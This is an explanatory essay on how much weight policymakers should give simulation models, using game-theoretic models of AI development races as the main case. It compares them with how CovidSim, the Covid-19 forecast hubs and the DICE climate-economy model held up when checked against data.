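# How much weight simulation models of AI races and regulation deserve in policy decisions

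## What the models are and how their results reach a decision

An AI race is a competition between AI developers or countries in which being first brings rewards and taking precautions slows a competitor down. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists build mathematical games and computer simulations of such races, and many of them use the results to give advice on regulation, transparency between companies and agreements to slow down. A policymaker who receives that advice has to judge the evidential weight of the results, meaning how much they should change a reasonable person's confidence in a stated claim.

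In autumn 2026, people disagreed about whether the leading AI developers could slow down without handing the lead to a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower improvement of the most capable models, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported the standard reply, given by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026) reported that Chinese AI experts also rejected the calls.

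Both sides were reasoning from some model of a race, whether or not anyone had written it down. Johnson assumed that China would carry on and that the lead is worth a great deal. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, so that others can check a promise to slow down. That only makes sense if companies would hold back once they trusted their rivals to do the same. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations used the textbook name for this situation in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), writing that the companies seem to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

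### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

A game-theoretic model is a mathematical description of players, their choices and their payoffs. Solving it means finding what each player would do given what the others do. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, in profit, security or whatever else the modeller thinks that player cares about. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. It is an equilibrium for both friends to go to the same shop, whichever shop that is. The theory identifies these two stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the friends will end up in.

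Here is the prisoner's dilemma for two AI companies, with invented payoffs:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down, so A races. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down, so A still races. The same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both race and each gets 2, although each could have had 3 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking it.

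The game can change if racing risks a disaster that would harm both companies. If one racer is enough to create the risk, a second adds nothing to it, and the expected loss is 1.5 for each company, then every payoff falls by 1.5 except those in the top left cell, where both slow down. If B slows down, A now gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by slowing, so A slows. If B races, A gets 0.5 by racing and −0.5 by slowing, so A still races. There are now two equilibria, one in which both slow down and one in which both race, and the problem is whether each company trusts the other to slow down. With an expected loss of 0.5, the game would have stayed a prisoner's dilemma. The switch comes at a loss of 1, the amount a company would gain without the danger by racing against a rival that slows down.

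So anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma is already assuming how large and how likely a disaster is. Roussel and colleagues draw a similar distinction with a richer model. They sort races between two states into four types and find the prisoner's dilemma within only one of them and a trust problem in another.

### Three families of model

Individual-based epidemic simulations are a type of agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many individual actors follow rules and the overall outcome emerges from their interaction. The best-known epidemic simulation of this kind is CovidSim, which a group at Imperial College London used in the Covid-19 pandemic. The modellers give it an artificial population arranged in households, schools and workplaces; figures for how contagious the virus is and how many infected people need a hospital bed; and a policy such as closing schools,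 with a guess at how many people will comply. The program then simulates the infection passing from person to person and produces daily counts of infections, occupied beds and deaths, which the modellers can compare with a run without the policy. Because chance affects every step, they run the program many times.

A climate-economy model, or integrated assessment model, combines the economy, energy use and the climate to compare climate policies. In DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed, the inputs include population growth, productivity, the response of temperature to carbon dioxide and a discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A damage function converts warming into lost income. In the 2016 version, the loss was about 0.24 percent of world output times the square of the warming in degrees Celsius, so 3 degrees of warming cost roughly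 2 percent. One output is the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The modeller calculates it by running the model twice, the second time with slightly higher emissions, then discounting the difference in income over all later years and dividing the total by the extra tonnes.

Models of AI races come in two main kinds. In equilibrium models, each player works out its best strategy given what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies, each of which chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading company's capability is above the threshold, a disaster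 may permanently end both companies' profits, and the risk grows as capability moves further above the threshold. The model shows whether mutual racing, mutual restraint or either one can be an equilibrium for each combination of danger, safety progress and profits.

The second kind uses evolutionary game theory, which models a population whose members copy strategies that earn more instead of calculating the best one. Many of these studies use a game in which every competitor repeatedly chooses between slower, safe development and faster, unsafe development. The modeller sets the size of the prize, the speed gained by developing unsafely, the chance of a setback and how strongly members tend to copy whoever is doing well. The model then gives the share of the population that ends up developing unsafely. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which puts language models into the same game, calls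 the game idealised and says it does not fully model a real AI company.

The three families of models also reach decision-makers by different routes. Epidemic modellers have sat on the committees that advise ministers. US agencies have used the social cost of carbon in cost-benefit analyses of new rules. AI race models reach decision-makers mostly as arguments. Fudenberg and Koh's paper, dated 24 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay came out, opens with his proposal. People who repeat a model's result as an argument can easily drop its conditions. A speechwriter, for example, might shorten "restraint can be an equilibrium if the danger is high enough" to "companies will restrain themselves".

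### How to check a model

Verification means checking that the code or the mathematics does what its authors say it does. A model can pass this check and still have nothing to do with the world. Verifying the table above took a few subtractions. Verifying Fudenberg and Koh means going through proofs, and verifying an epidemic simulation means reading and re-running thousands of lines of code.

Validation means checking a model against the world for a particular use. An epidemic simulation may be good enough to plan hospital beds for the next fortnight but poor at comparing school policies for the next winter, so the description "a validated model" is incomplete unless it names the use.

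Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches known data, for instance by adjusting contagiousness until the simulated deaths follow the recorded ones. It is necessary, but the same data can't then serve as an independent test of the model. A close fit to those deaths is therefore very little evidence that the model can predict next month's deaths.

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Raising the expected loss in the two-company game from 0.5 to 1.5 was a small sensitivity analysis, and the output changed a lot.

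A structural assumption is a choice about what the model contains and how its parts are connected, rather than about the value of a number in it. The two-company game assumes that the disaster hurts both companies, whoever caused it, and this assumption is easy to miss. Suppose instead that the disaster hurts only a company that races, with the loss still at 1.5. Against a rival that slows down, a company now gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Against a rival that races, it gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Each company therefore slows down whatever the other does, and the trust problem is gone. No amount of varying the 1.5 in the first version would have revealed this, which is why a long sensitivity analysis can give false comfort.

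The last distinction is between wording a model's output as a forecast and wording it as a projection. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a projection is a claim about what would happen if stated assumptions held. "Deaths will pass 10,000 by May" is a forecast. "If people go on mixing as they do now, deaths would pass 10,000 by May" is a projection. If the government closes the schools in March and deaths stop at 4,000, the projection has not failed, because people did not go on mixing as before. Critics often overlook this. Modellers can also use it to deflect criticism, since a projection can never be shown to be wrong if nobody wrote down its conditions precisely.

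### Four uses and their tests

People use models for four different jobs, and success at one says little about the others.

The most demanding use of a model is to forecast an outcome. The test is to compare several forecasts with data that the modeller did not have when making them. Holding back part of an old data set is a weaker check than it looks, because the modeller usually knows the held-back part and can keep adjusting the model until it fits, or publish only the versions that fit.

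To test a projection made under stated conditions, someone has to check whether those conditions held and, if they did not, re-run the model with the actual conditions before comparing its results with events. This is laborious but possible for an epidemic, because there are records of when schools closed and how much people moved about. A projection of what would happen if the United States and China both paused AI development cannot yet be checked against events, because neither has paused.

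A model can also show that a mechanism is possible. In work published around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling moved two kinds of counter around a board and found that sharp segregation can arise even when everyone is content to have only about a third of their neighbours be of their own kind. This one example was enough to show that segregation in a city does not prove its inhabitants are strongly prejudiced, though it did not explain segregation in any actual city. A model used this way needs verification and a check that the effect does not depend on an unusual setting.

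AI race models are at their strongest when they show that an outcome is possible. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can be in a state's own interest, and a model is a fair way to answer people who say that it never could be. They also write that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible. That claim needs a different kind of test, because it depends on how governments in fact weigh a disaster against winning. They support it with expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The statements and polls show growing worry among researchers and the public, but they are much weaker evidence of how a government would make that trade-off. Government actions are more direct evidence, though a government can act on a risk without being ready to give up a lead for it.

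Ranking policies is the use of a simulation that comes closest to what a policymaker needs. A ranking can be right even when the forecasts behind it are wrong. A simulation that overstates every death toll by a third, for example, still puts the policies in the right order. But this holds only if the error affects all the policies alike, so modelers should test a ranking by repeating it across the whole plausible range of inputs and with different model structures. For the companies in the table, the ranking of a fine of 1.5 for racing against a mutual promise to slow down depends on the expected shared loss, which nobody has measured. If that loss is 0.5, the fine makes both companies slow down and the promise is worthless. If it is 1.5, a promise that both believe is enough to slow them down without an enforcement agency.

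### What makes the AI case harder

An AI race has only a handful of serious competitors, so their individual quirks don't cancel out the way most people's do in an epidemic simulation covering millions. Roussel and colleagues model only two players, reasoning that very few places have the computing infrastructure and the talent, and Fudenberg and Koh model two companies. Using so few players is defensible, but it means that one chief executive's change of mind can overturn the result. The small number of competitors also fits poorly with evolutionary models, where strategies spread by imitation through a population.

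Nobody has seen a race to advanced AI run to its end, so models can't be checked against an outcome, and it is risky to borrow assumptions from models of other dangers. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI differs from the two usual comparisons, climate disaster and nuclear weapons. In climate models everyone shares the risk and the difficulty is getting anyone to contribute to preventing it, whereas in AI the winners may take most of the gains and the risks are more individual. They also argue that AI developers and their immediate users are more exposed to harm from their own systems than nuclear powers are to accidental harm from their own arsenals. Roussel and colleagues and Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster that strikes all the players together, which is closer to the climate case. The two-company game showed that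 who bears the harm can determine whether there is a trust problem at all, and researchers have not settled who would bear it. Han and colleagues add that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and leave out users, whose trust or distrust could speed a race up or slow it down.

Public data on the key quantities are scarce. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies often keep their internal capabilities private, so an outsider may not know who is ahead or by how much. Estimates of the danger itself rest only on opinion. Roussel and colleagues set the chance of catastrophe in a race at 15 percent and cite surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes of the worst kind. Such answers fit 8 or 25 percent about as well as 15, and Roussel and colleagues themselves warn of large uncertainty in the surveys.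 Some of the private information may become available, as Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Modellers could learn more about capabilities and safety practice from the evaluators' access, but hardly anything about how likely a catastrophe is.

Epidemic simulations and climate-economy models are still worth studying first because outsiders have re-run them and compared their results with events, and governments have acted on them, sometimes badly. Their history can show which checks catch errors and how officials misread results. These lessons can apply to AI models even if AI companies don't behave like viruses or carbon markets.

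## How epidemic simulations fared when re-run and compared with outcomes

Several groups have tested CovidSim since March 2020. Others in Britain and the United States have compared later Covid-19 models with hospital and death records, in some cases week by week for more than a year.

### How CovidSim works

CovidSim began as a program for planning against pandemic influenza. Imperial College researchers described it in papers from 2005 and 2006. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted it to Covid-19 and ran it for Great Britain and the United States.

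The program first builds a simulated population by spreading people across the country according to population density data and grouping them into households that match the census in size and age. It then adds schools with realistic class sizes and workplaces of realistic size, and assigns people to workplaces based on commuting distances.

In the model, an infectious person can infect members of the same household, people at the same school or workplace, and strangers in the wider community. The chance of infecting a stranger depends on how far apart the two people live. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. The modellers gave each person in a school twice as many contacts as people have in other places, because doubling the contacts had reproduced how many children caught influenza in past pandemics. Symptoms appear about five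 days after infection, and people become infectious roughly 12 hours before they appear. People with symptoms are 50 percent more infectious than those without.

The chance of needing a hospital bed or intensive care, or of dying, rises with age. Under the model's settings, 4.4 percent of infected people across the whole British population would go to hospital and 0.9 percent would die.

The program represents a policy as a change in contact rates. Under case isolation, for example, people with symptoms stay at home for seven days and cut their contacts outside the household by 75 percent, and the modellers assumed that 70 percent would comply. School closure removes contacts at school but raises contacts at home by 50 percent for students' families and contacts in the community by 25 percent. These figures were educated guesses, because no modern country outside Asia had yet tried such measures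 for long.

### The projections of March 2020

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Ferguson and colleagues set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They adjusted the number of early infections so that simulated deaths matched those recorded by 14 March 2020.

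They projected that if nobody did anything, which they called unlikely, 81 percent of people would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. They then compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which pushes the reproduction number below 1 so that cases fall. The table gives their results for Great Britain at an R0 of 2.4. Its figures for the three-month policies come from applying their percentage reductions to the 510,000 deaths.

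| Policy | Duration | Projected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 510,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s | 3 months (4 for over-70s) | about 260,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of over-70s, school and university closure | 3 months (4 for over-70s) | about 350,000–360,000 |
| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of everyone | on and off for 2 years | 85,000–98,000 |
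| Case isolation, household quarantine, distancing of everyone, school and university closure | on and off for 2 years | 8,700–39,000 |

In the two-year policies, the government switches on distancing and school closure when weekly new intensive-care cases pass a trigger. The ranges show the results for triggers of 60 and 400 cases. Even under the best mitigation policy, patients would have needed at least eight times the available intensive-care beds, so Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. They added that distancing would have to be in place for at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, and that nobody knew whether a society could sustain this.

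The report by Ferguson and colleagues helped move the British government from slowing the epidemic to suppressing it in the days before the first lockdown of 23 March 2020. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* that the report had not modelled the lockdown itself.

### Re-running the code

Imperial College never released the original program, but it worked with Microsoft and others on a cleaned-up public version. In the spring of 2020, programmers who read that version complained that the code was old, hard to follow and thinly tested. Their most serious complaint was that two runs with identical settings could give different results, because nobody can check a program properly if its results can't be reproduced.

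Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, led an independent check of the public version. According to Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results*, his output was identical to Ferguson's from the same version, and most of it was within 5 percent of the figures published in March. The remaining differences arose because the programmers had made the code repeatable, the population files were slightly different, and the new figures averaged ten runs, whereas the March figures came from a single run. John Carmack, a video game developer who had helped to tidy the code, found bugs, but generally in parts of the program that the simulations did not use.

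Computational scientists who obtained the original program also reproduced the March results exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud service; they failed on a Linux machine. The complaint about repeatability therefore had some merit, but it does not support the stronger claim that programming errors produced the headline figures.

Eglen's check was a fairly narrow form of verification. He ran Imperial's own code and summarised the output with scripts that Ferguson had supplied, so he would not have caught a mistake in the design. A stricter method is to write a new program from the published description alone. Another group did this for the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's model, which also shaped British policy. They rebuilt it as an agent-based model of one small county, Rutland, with 39,697 simulated people, and recovered the main features of the original's policy results.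 When two separately written programs agree, a coding error is an unlikely explanation for the result, but the assumptions they share may still be false.

### Changing the inputs

CovidSim has 940 input parameters. Many, such as the vaccine settings, had no bearing on policy in March 2020. In 2021 computational scientists from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity analysis of the rest. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 parameters, varied them in trial rounds and kept the 19 that affected the output most. They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, using a different combination of values each time.

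Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before people with symptoms isolate, and the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious). The details of geography and who mixes with whom, which give the simulation much of its realistic look, had comparatively little effect.

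The scientists measured how much the program magnified uncertainty by comparing the relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of its inputs with that of its output. The average for the inputs was 0.195. For predicted deaths, it was 0.61 in the scenario with the strictest controls, about three times the input figure, and 0.39 in the looser one, about twice the input figure.

The March report gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the strictest scenario. Across the 3,000 runs, the mean was almost twice that, and a long tail of results reached five or six times 8,700. An official who planned hospital beds around the single figure could have ended up with far too few. The uncertainty matters much less for the choice between suppression and doing nothing, because six times 8,700 is about 52,000, roughly a tenth of the 510,000 deaths projected without any policy.

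The analysis probably understates the uncertainty, because the scientists held R0 and the intensive-care triggers fixed within each scenario and did not vary any structural assumptions. Even with 19 parameters varying, the simulated range did not cover the recorded British deaths well in either scenario, and the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at the start in both.

### Fitting the first wave

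Rice and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, looked for settings that would have matched the first wave. They ran the public version of CovidSim with all four main suppression measures starting in late March. They set the early infections to produce about 15,600 simulated deaths by 9 April and tried several values of R0. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted the recorded deaths best. The epidemic also seemed to have started earlier than the March report assumed.

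The best-fitting values lie entirely above the range of 2.0 to 2.6 that Ferguson and colleagues had explored. Their sensitivity analysis usefully showed that the ranking of policies barely changed within that range, but the range was too narrow. The error mattered most for timing. Ferguson and colleagues had started their simulated epidemic with infections doubling every five days, whereas Rice and colleagues put the British doubling time in early March at perhaps three days. A week's delay multiplies infections by about five if they double every three days, compared with about 2.6 if they double every five.

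Rice and colleagues concluded that CovidSim "would have produced a good forecast" with a reproduction number of about 3.5. That wording is generous, because they chose the number after seeing the deaths and had already matched the simulation to the death toll of 9 April. The good fit is therefore a result of calibration and only weak evidence of forecasting skill. They acknowledge that changes to other settings could also have fitted the data. They did show that the model's structure could produce the British first wave, which was not guaranteed.

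### The school closure result

In the table above, adding school and university closure to the best three-month mitigation policy raises projected deaths by roughly 90,000 to 100,000. This was the Edinburgh group's most controversial finding, but it was already in the March report, where few people had noticed it.

Rice and colleagues traced the cause by splitting the simulated cases by age. Without closures, a single wave passes mostly through younger people while the over-70s keep their distance, and it leaves enough immunity in the population to protect the over-70s afterwards. With closures, far fewer young people catch the virus in the first wave. When schools reopen, a second wave spreads among the young and reaches the over-70s as they come out of isolation. To test whether the cause was instead children infecting their grandparents at home, the group raised household infection to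 an extreme level, which made hardly any difference.

CovidSim's finding that closing schools raises deaths depends on the measures ending after about three months and never returning, and on no vaccine arriving. Under the two-year suppression policies, closing schools instead cuts projected deaths from 85,000 to 8,700 at the lowest trigger. Whether school closure raises or lowers projected deaths therefore depends on what the modeller assumes the government will do next. England began vaccinating on 8 December 2020 and the government imposed two further lockdowns, so the conditions for the higher death toll did not hold.

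The University of Edinburgh left those conditions out of its headline, *Shutting schools increases Covid-19 deaths, study finds*. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which gathers scientists' reactions for journalists, that they were concerned people would take such statements out of context and apply them to the wave then under way, in which universities seemed to be hotspots.

A later simulation partly supports the Edinburgh result. *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* compares the epidemics of 74 countries with simulated versions in which schools stayed open. The median estimated effect of closures ranges from a 73 percent reduction in deaths in Thailand to a 7 percent increase in the United Kingdom. The British estimate is in the same direction as the Edinburgh result but far smaller. It also comes from a model, because no one observed the same country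 with its schools both open and closed.

### Projections for leaving lockdown

England left its third lockdown in steps during 2021. Teams from Imperial College, the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and the University of Warwick projected in advance how each step would affect hospital admissions. In *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data*, the Warwick team reports a high level of agreement between its own six sets of projections and the epidemic that followed. Up to September 2021, daily admissions generally lay within the projected 95 percent ranges.

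But the ranges were often very wide, and the team judged the match by eye without calculating a score. In the projections of February 2021, several errors also cancelled out. The modellers underestimated how well vaccines protected people and overestimated how quickly people would drop their precautions, and both errors pushed projected admissions up. They also overestimated how fast England would roll out vaccines, and they could not include the Delta variant, which later raised the reproduction number by an estimated 67 percent. Both of these pushed the projections down. Projected deaths were too high, probably because treatment had improved.

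The projections were useful for hospital planning, because a planner who had prepared for the whole projected range would have coped well enough. Their agreement with outcomes is only weak evidence that the model had the workings of the epidemic right. Human behaviour was the hardest part to predict. The first sets of projections assumed that people would mix more as soon as the law allowed it, but many stayed cautious for months, then mixed much more during the European football championship, and then withdrew again when large numbers of them received phone app alerts to isolate.

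### Scoring short-term forecasts

In April 2020 a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up a stricter test, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format before anyone knew the outcome. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 models on their forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead, in 55 locations over 79 weeks.

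The score penalises a forecast for missing the outcome and for giving a range so wide that it could hardly miss. The evaluation compared every model with a baseline that predicts next week's deaths will equal last week's. Nine of the other models did no better than this crude baseline, and one had more than three times as much error.

The most reliable forecasts came from the ensemble, which combines all eligible forecasts into one. Its error was 39 percent below the baseline, compared with 37 percent for the best single model, and using it did not require knowing in advance which team would do best. The ensemble beat the baseline in every location, which no single model did, although it was rarely the most accurate forecast for any particular week and place.

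The ensemble's uncertainty ranges were also more reliable. A 95 percent range should contain the outcome about 95 times in 100. The ensemble's ranges did so 90 times in 100, but the rate for three of the single models was below 35, so officials who took those models' ranges at face value would have seen outcomes fall outside them about two times in three.

All the models performed poorly when officials most needed them, tending to forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Four-week forecasts had about 76 percent more error than one-week forecasts. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was about three to four times the error at one week.

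### Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

Projections over several months are harder to score, because people react to the epidemic and sometimes to the projection. The projection of 510,000 deaths is the extreme case. Publishing it helped bring about policies that prevented that outcome, and Ferguson and colleagues had thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour even without orders. Nobody can observe how the epidemic would have gone without those policies or any change in behaviour. A low death toll after a lockdown is what one would expect whether the projection was right or much too high.

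The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, partly worked around this problem. In nearly every round, its organisers wrote four scenarios by combining two levels of each of two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less contagious variant. Between four and nine teams then projected outcomes for all four scenarios, from three months to a year ahead.

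Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, later checked the scenarios separately from the models. They first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the remaining weeks, they used vaccination records and estimates of how the variants behaved to pick the scenarios closest to what had happened, and scored the models only on those. If a scenario assumed 80 percent vaccine uptake and the real figure was 60, for example, a bad projection under that scenario would not count against the model.

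The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated their assumptions, and the organisers withheld one round when Omicron appeared. Where the assumptions held, the ensemble was again the safest choice. Its 95 percent ranges contained the recorded deaths 78 percent of the time, against 49 percent or less for three quarters of the single models. It had 58 percent less error on deaths than a model that assumed no change. But it correctly projected an increase in only 24 percent of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising.

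Separating the two kinds of error also made it harder to blame failures on wrong scenario assumptions. In mid-2021 the scenarios covered the true contagiousness of the Delta variant, and in one of the two rounds they also got vaccine uptake right. The projections still missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. Howerton and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and people taking fewer precautions during an early-summer lull. At least part of the error therefore came from the models or from things the scenarios left unspecified.

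Howerton and colleagues lacked adequate data to check the assumptions about distancing and other restrictions. Choosing the most realistic scenario afterward also gives the models some advantage. In 43 percent of the comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not produce the best projections, so the ensemble was sometimes accurate for the wrong reasons. Howerton and colleagues suggest re-running the models with the actual conditions, which would be a cleaner test.

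### Did the models fail?

Critics of the Covid-19 models argued that the projections were usually far too pessimistic and that governments had imposed very costly measures based on them. Some disputed the models' assumptions. *The coronavirus response*, a 2020 critique subtitled "Boxed in by models", examines Imperial's March report and its later estimate of the deaths that restrictions had prevented in 11 European countries. Both compare an epidemic with restrictions to one without them. If people would have stayed at home anyway, a comparison with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour overstates the effect of the government's orders.

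Modellers usually reply that projections are not forecasts. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* makes this argument, but also accepts that projections must stay broadly consistent with events if planners are to use them. The reply is a sound defence of the 510,000 figure, because Ferguson and colleagues stated the condition the figure depended on, and that condition did not hold.

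This defence does not apply to the Forecast Hub teams, who had agreed to forecast what would happen and often gave ranges that were much too narrow. It also does not answer the objection about credit, which a modeller can meet only by simulating how people would behave without orders. The Warwick team's experience suggests that modellers understand this part of an epidemic least.

The combined forecast of deaths beat a simple baseline in every American state, so the critics' broader claim that forecasting failed is too strong for forecasts a few weeks ahead. The critics have a good case for turning points and for anything much beyond three or four months. The re-runs made it unlikely that a coding error explained the simulation's results. They also pointed to a faster epidemic than Ferguson and colleagues had simulated, which strengthened the case for acting quickly in March 2020. However,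 the sensitivity analysis showed that the exact death tolls projected under suppression had deserved little confidence.

### What the tests needed

This checking depended on frequent data on outcomes. Health authorities published deaths daily or weekly for every state, so Cramer and colleagues could compare thousands of forecasts per model with what happened. Because the epidemic came in waves, a team that missed the summer wave of 2020 could revise its model before the winter, and evaluators could see whether a good score was more than luck. Public code allowed the Edinburgh physicists to find out why school closures raised deaths in the model, which they could not have learned from the published tables alone. The teams also recorded their predictions in advance. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* held more than 92 million of them by May 2022, so teams could not drop the bad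 ones unnoticed.

AI race modelers can already publish their code and proofs and make dated predictions. They can't yet compare those predictions with outcomes, because the race is unfinished and nobody publishes a weekly count of the precautions that companies skip. They also lack an agreed baseline to beat, such as the epidemic forecast that deaths will stay at last week's level.

The Scenario Modeling Hub's method would also be hard to apply to models of AI races. It worked because the evaluators could look up how many people had been vaccinated and which variant was spreading. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies, the result depends on how far the leader's capability has moved beyond a safety threshold, and no one knows how to measure that distance. If the companies raced under conditions where the model's only equilibrium is restraint, its defenders could reply that the companies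 saw less danger than the model assumed, and at present nobody could check this claim.

The effect of projections on people's behavior may also be a bigger problem for models of AI races. Millions of people had to change their habits before the conditions assumed in the March 2020 epidemic projections no longer held. In an AI race, a few executives could read a paper and change course, making its projection untestable within a week.

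## How climate-economy models fared against data and events

Climate economists use the name "integrated assessment model" for two different tools, which Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, separates by purpose. Cost-benefit models such as DICE put a price on the harm from warming and look for the carbon price and emissions that would leave the world best off. Detailed process models describe power plants, fuels, transport and land use much more closely, often without adding up the damage from warming. Modellers typically give a process model a target, such as 2 degrees of warming, and the program searches for a cheap way to meet it. The result is an emissions pathway, a year-by-year account of what the world builds, burns and emits.

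Nobody can observe the social cost of carbon, because most of the harm from a tonne emitted today lies decades or centuries ahead. Critics of cost-benefit models have therefore had to challenge the inputs. Detailed process models have projected quantities such as the cost of solar power in 2020, which anyone can now compare with the actual figures.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a sum of money

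Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out the 2023 version of DICE. World output depends on capital, labour and productivity. Producing it causes emissions, at a rate per dollar that falls as technology improves. The emissions build up in the air, and a small climate module converts them into a rise in the world's average temperature. The damage function then gives the share of output lost:

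loss in percent of world output = 0.3467 × (warming in °C)²

The loss is 3.12 percent at 3 degrees (0.3467 × 9) and 12.5 percent at 6 degrees (0.3467 × 36). Both losses are nearly one and a half times those in the 2016 version.

The last step is discounting. A loss of 100 dollars in 100 years is worth 100 / (1 + r)^100 today, where r is the yearly discount rate. That is about 23 dollars at 1.5 percent, 5 dollars at 3 percent and 80 cents at 5 percent. Raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent therefore divides the present value of the loss by about 30, whereas doubling the warming from 3 to 6 degrees only quadruples it.

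DICE calculates its discount rate using two set numbers. The first, which Barrage and Nordhaus set at 1 percent, is how much less people's well-being counts for each year it lies in the future. The second, set at 1.5, is how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. The discount rate is roughly the first number plus the second times the growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption per person grows 2 percent a year, the discount rate is about 4 percent, close to DICE's average of 3.9 percent for 2020 to 2100.

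| Input to DICE | Evidence behind it | What the modeller has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Population | UN projections | Whether they will hold for a century |
| Warming per tonne emitted | Physics and temperature records | Which value to take from a range |
| Damage at 1 to 4 °C | Published damage studies, plus one on tipping points | How much to add for missing harms |
| Damage above 4 °C | Very little | The shape of the curve |
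| Cost of replacing the last fossil fuels | Results from detailed process models | How fast the cost will fall |
| Discount rate | Interest rates and returns on capital | Whether markets are a fair guide to what people owe later generations |

To reach the 3.12 percent loss at 3 degrees, Barrage and Nordhaus took 1.62 percentage points from a review of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points, then added 0.5 points as a "judgmental adjustment" for harms that nobody has reliably measured. The studies in the review generally leave out biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

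At high temperatures, the squared term matters more than the half point. A cubic curve that also gives 3.12 percent at 3 degrees gives 25 percent at 6 degrees, twice the DICE figure, and there is hardly any evidence above 4 degrees for choosing between the two. Barrage and Nordhaus warn about using their formula in that range.

Using one global temperature is another structural assumption. *Economic consequences of the spatial and temporal variability of climate change* (Estrada, Tol and Botzen, 2023) found that it biases damage estimates strongly downwards, because some places warm much more than others.

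### Pindyck's objection

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has made the best-known case against climate-economy models. His *Climate Change Policy* (2013) concluded that we learn "very little" from them. His *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015) argued that they create an illusion of knowledge that can mislead policymakers.

Pindyck first argues that a modeller can get a social cost of carbon of a few dollars a tonne or several hundred just by changing the discount rate. Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and got 11 dollars, while the British economist Nicholas Stern used a low one and his results implied more than 200. Pindyck concludes that once people have settled on a discount rate, they hardly need the model.

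Pindyck is harsher still about the damage function, which he says modellers made up "out of thin air". Economists have data on how weather affects output, but only for small fluctuations over short periods, and nobody has observed how 5 degrees of warming affects an economy over 50 years. Pindyck thinks the small chance of such a catastrophe is the main reason to cut emissions sharply, so the models are least reliable about the outcomes that matter most to that decision.

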